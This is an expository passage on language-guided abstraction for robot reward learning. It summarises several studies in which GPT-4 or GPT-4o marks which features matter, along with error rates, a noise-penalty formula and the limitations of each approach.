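A language model can label far more features as relevant or irrelevant than a person has patience for. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 an instruction such as "bring me something to drink water out of" and asked whether each type of object and each colour was relevant. The policy received an image that showed only the objects GPT-4 had labelled relevant. These policies performed about as well as policies based on selections by 18 people, and the model's selections took much less human time. The method requires that software can separate each feature from the scene and that words can describe it, which is harder for relative position than for colour.

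The instruction may also leave out something the user cares about. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who says "throw away the can" but wants the robot to keep away from electronics. From the instruction alone, a laptop on the table would seem irrelevant. Their method looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the user's behavior differs in a way the instruction doesn't explain. The language model then proposes preferences that would explain the difference and assigns each a probability. If no explanation stands out, the robot asks the user.

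Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, apply a similar comparison to rewards. The robot computes the best movement under its current reward. A language model then compares this movement with the user's demonstration, names a missing feature and writes code to measure it. The process repeats until the learned reward explains the demonstration. In the simulated experiments, however, a program used the true list of features to determine when to stop, and a designer would not have that list.

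*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a language model misjudges relevance. A robot arm had to hand over a mug while following instructions such as "stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o received 19 numbers describing the gripper's position and orientation and the positions of the table, laptop and person, and marked the ones that mattered. For ambiguous instructions such as "stay away", the study also tested having GPT-5 first clarify the instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path.

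| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that mattered | Share of numbers that mattered and were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

The last column matters most for harmful invariance. Marking an irrelevant number as relevant only makes learning less efficient, but missing a relevant one teaches the reward model to ignore it. Clarifying the instructions improved the first figure but did not reduce these misses.

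What the designer does with the model's answer also matters. Setting every unmarked number to zero worked poorly with GPT-4o's selections, because the reward model could never recover a number that GPT-4o had wrongly left out. Hwang and colleagues instead added random noise to the unmarked numbers and penalized changes in the reward:

$$\lambda \sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\left| r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell) \right|$$

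Here $m_j$ is 1 if GPT-4o marked number $j$ and 0 otherwise, $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with noise added to that number, $\ell$ is the instruction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If GPT-4o wrongly leaves a number unmarked, demonstrations that depend on that number can outweigh the penalty. The method performed well despite GPT-4o's mistakes. A version without relevance judgements needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

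This lets a designer use an assumption about relevance while still letting the data correct it. But the correction works only if some demonstration depends on the feature. GPT-4o could also judge only the 19 numbers on its list, none of which was a colour.
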